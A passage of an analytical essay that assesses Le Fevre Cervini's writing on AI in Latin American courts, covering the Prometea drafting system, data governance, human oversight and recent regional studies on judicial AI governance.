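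So the EU regulates both, and Le Fevre's choice between technology and products turned out to be too narrow. The reason for preferring products was that their uses are known, which is mostly not true of a general-purpose model, even if a model on the market counts as a product. Because the technology is still developing, the Act lets the Commission update the list of high-risk uses and the threshold for the most powerful models, which seems a better response to uncertainty than waiting.

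His doubt about human beings has proved well founded. The Act's duties all fall on the people and organisations that make or use AI. Those who supervise a high-risk system must also be able to notice their own tendency to trust it too much.

### Advice for Latin American courts

A year after the talk, Le Fevre Cervini (2021) gave a hopeful answer with many conditions in *Can artificial intelligence improve the administration of justice?*, which CAF published on 19 August 2021. According to the article's author note, he was leading work on collaboration at the Directorate-General for Informatics, which is probably the department he left unnamed in his 2024 CV.

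He starts with the obstacles to AI in Latin America, where countries have developed unevenly and some organisations still use processes and technology from 70 years ago. Poverty and missing infrastructure exist alongside digital systems that have barely begun to connect with one another. AI can do little for a court whose files are on paper, or for a citizen who cannot get online. Stringhini (2018), in *Administración Pública Inteligente*, reports that 80% of Argentine households had internet access in 2018 but only 63% had a computer. In San Juan, in the west of the country, 53% had one.

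Le Fevre calls data governance the "oxygen of automation". He wants software to process data so that officials can do their work better, which is only possible if the data are sound. Otherwise, AI may increase discrimination and disproportionately harm marginalised communities. He therefore asks public bodies to check the data for unintended bias, errors and gaps when they train, test and use a system.

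This is harder in a court than he makes it sound, because much of the data consists of past decisions. A check for gaps and errors will find a missing file or a wrong date, but it won't show that a court has evicted poor tenants too readily for twenty years, because the record of its decisions may be complete and accurate. A system trained on that record would repeat the pattern and score well in tests. Someone has to decide whether the old rulings were fair, and that is a question for lawyers and legislators more than for data managers.

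The article then gives six lessons for public bodies, taken from a study of AI in the public sector that CAF was about to publish:

- Aim to make the technology inclusive.
- Diagnose the organisation before designing a system for it.
- Train staff in digital skills, and help them to unlearn the old ways of working.
- Design for the user, in language that everyone can understand.
- Keep human control throughout the system's life cycle.
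- Do not import procedures from countries with different cultures and economies, because they can backfire.

The lesson on human control requires more than a judge's signature on a draft. Signing gives the judge control at only one point, after other people have chosen the data, set the options and decided which cases go through the system. Control over the whole life cycle would also mean that someone in the court can question those choices and switch the system off if it performs badly.

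His warning about foreign methods is sensible but too strong, since he writes that they "could only" produce the opposite of the intended effect. In the same article he recommends a European list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. He credits the list partly to the OECD, but it comes from the European Commission's expert group. The two positions are compatible if principles are easier to adopt abroad than procedures. Almost any country can accept that someone should check a system for bias, but where there are very few auditors, requiring a specialist audit before every update may achieve nothing beyond extra paperwork.

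Le Fevre concludes that automation would shorten legal proceedings, make justice more efficient and so help the state respond more fairly. He argues similarly from efficiency to trust in his post about the OECD paper, but his case is stronger here because delay can itself be an injustice. Someone who waits two years for a ruling on a housing benefit is harmed by the wait even if they win. The objection about wrong decisions still applies. In *Entre celeridad y garantías*, Cirilo Mel (2026) warns of a "risky idealisation" of AI in Peru's courts and sets speed against the guarantees that protect people in legal proceedings. Her article appeared in a human rights journal of Universidad Austral, one of Le Fevre's two Argentine universities.

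In August 2022, CAF published his longer treatment of the subject, *Uso estratégico de datos e inteligencia artificial en la justicia*, as the sixth in a set of reports. Le Fevre Cervini (2022) describes how Latin American countries designed and introduced AI in their justice systems, for different purposes and with different levels of sophistication. He covers what they achieved, what helped and what hindered them, and recommends ways to make justice bodies' services more efficient. The aim is an "intelligent bureaucracy" that is also more transparent.

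The obstacles he names there are resistance to change among the people who work in the system, the need for case law to adapt, and outdated processes. None of them is a fault in the software. Some of the resistance is surely habit, but a judge who refuses a tool because she cannot follow how it reached its answer is doing her job. A court that wants to use AI well needs to distinguish between the two.

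CETyS, a centre at Argentina's Universidad de San Andrés, was studying the same problem at the time. Its 2020 and 2021 studies, *Preparación del sector judicial para la Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina*, examined how ready courts were for AI in countries including Argentina, Chile and Colombia. This is roughly the diagnosis Le Fevre recommends, applied to whole court systems.

### Prometea

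Le Fevre also published an article in 2020 on Prometea, an Argentine system that drafts legal documents. His laboratory developed it with the Buenos Aires city public prosecutor's office, according to Corvalán (2020), in *Prometea*. Juan Gustavo Corvalán, a deputy prosecutor general in the city, had earlier presented it as the first Latin American AI in the service of justice (Corvalán, in *Inteligencia artificial*). Le Fevre was therefore writing about his own laboratory's work, though he probably had no part in creating Prometea, because it has been in use since 2017 and he joined the laboratory two years later.

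Prometea combines automation, language recognition and prediction. For routine paperwork it works as an expert system, a program that follows rules written by people. The official answers a few short questions, and the program fills in every document the procedure needs. For court cases it also predicts the outcome. Stringhini reports that it does so in under 20 seconds and is right 96% of the time.

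She also describes trials outside the courts. The city's civil registry corrects errors such as misspelt names and wrong dates in about 6,000 birth, marriage and death certificates a year. Without Prometea, a clerk needs 11 minutes for each certificate and can correct 720 a month, compared with 3,960 with the system. In a purchasing office, drafting tender documents took two hours by hand and one minute with Prometea. In the municipality of Campana, staff who appointed a new employee had to enter data 90 times across five documents, and Prometea reduced that to 17. Across all the trials, it cut typing errors by 99%.

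The time savings look smaller when compared with the workload. The registry has 6,000 certificates a year to correct, or 500 a month, which one clerk can already manage by hand. Prometea would cut this work from 1,100 hours a year to 200, freeing somewhat more than half of one clerk's time. That is useful, but far short of the "new paradigm" of the state that Stringhini sees in these results. In the purchasing office, staff took 29 days on average to reach the point of inviting bids. Drafting accounts for only two hours of that, so faster drafting alone would barely shorten the process.

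Nearly all of these figures come from people close to the system. Stringhini coordinates a University of Buenos Aires programme on AI and law, has written with Corvalán, and relies largely on his book and on material from the laboratory. The time savings are probably about right, because minutes and data entries are easy to count. The 96% figure is much harder to interpret. If it means that Prometea picked the same outcome an official would have, it measures agreement with existing practice, which may or may not be fair. The figure also depends on the mix of cases. If nine claims in ten end the same way, a program that always predicts that outcome will be right 90% of the time without reading the claims.

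Even if the 96% accuracy figure is right, 40 predictions in every thousand cases are wrong. Whether they hurt anyone depends on the official who reviews the drafts. That official sees 24 good drafts for every bad one and may understandably stop reading closely. Le Fevre does not explain in his lessons how to keep human control effective when reviewers get bored.

They also offer nothing specific to members of the public who deal with officials. Stringhini, though enthusiastic, thought that government decrees were not enough and called for a law on administrative procedure that would regulate intelligent systems, define what officials may do with them and set out people's rights. Le Fevre asks for transparency and accountability in general terms. A claimant would need something more definite, such as a right to know that software drafted the decision and to have a person review the case.

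### Chatbots and the recent evidence

In routine paperwork, Prometea fills in documents whose wording lawyers have settled in advance. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, the subject of a study UBA IALAB published in 2023, instead composes new text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a convincing reference to a ruling that no court ever gave. Reviewers have to check every reference in its drafts, which uses up part of the time saved.

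Le Fevre's six lessons assume that a public body decides to build or buy a system, and can diagnose itself and train its staff first. But a judge can open a chatbot in a browser without asking anyone. *Uses, Perceptions, and Governance*, a Universidad de los Andes study of AI in Colombia's judiciary, addresses this situation. It supports rules and guidelines for the people who work in the courts, safe and reliable tools for them to use, and evaluation of the results. Supplying tools is practical because a ban on public chatbots is more likely to work if staff have something else to use.

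*Gobernar la inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño, 2026), a policy paper for the Argentine think tank CIPPEC, argues that the question is now how to organise the use of AI in the courts, rather than whether to discuss it. It lists tasks that AI already performs or could perform, including searching and sorting documents, removing names and helping to draft.

In *Inteligencia artificial en el sistema judicial argentino*, a study from the same month, Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño (2026) write that adopting AI in the courts is more than a technological question. They list the challenges of privacy, bias, opacity, traceability, institutional responsibility and human supervision. Le Fevre had touched on nearly all of these in his 2021 article, but he did not mention traceability, a record of what the system did, which a court needs when something goes wrong.

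CEJA, a centre that studies justice systems in the Americas, covers the whole region in its December 2025 study, *Inteligencia Artificial en los Poderes Judiciales de las Americas*. The study's guidelines start with identifying the problems to solve, which is close to Le Fevre's advice to diagnose first. It distinguishes between kinds of use more than he did. It discusses separately tools that generate the content of a decision, output that no human supervises, and uses that replace the judge's will. CEJA favours a "differentiated" approach to adoption, which makes sense because a mistake in a draft judgment can do far more harm than one in a search tool. The study also covers who should supply the technology, which tools courts should authorise or prohibit, and what happens to court jobs. Le Fevre's six lessons cover retraining staff but none of these topics.

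His warning against copying is harder to assess. CEPC's *Inteligencia artificial y justicia* (2025), a Spanish dossier of legislation and initiatives, has entries for Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Uruguay, so a good part of the region is working on the subject for itself. Those countries can still learn from each other's results if someone records them. For a drafting tool, a useful start would be to count how often judges change the drafts and how often higher courts overturn the resulting rulings. If judges almost never change the drafts, that could mean either that the tool is excellent or that judges aren't reading what it produces.
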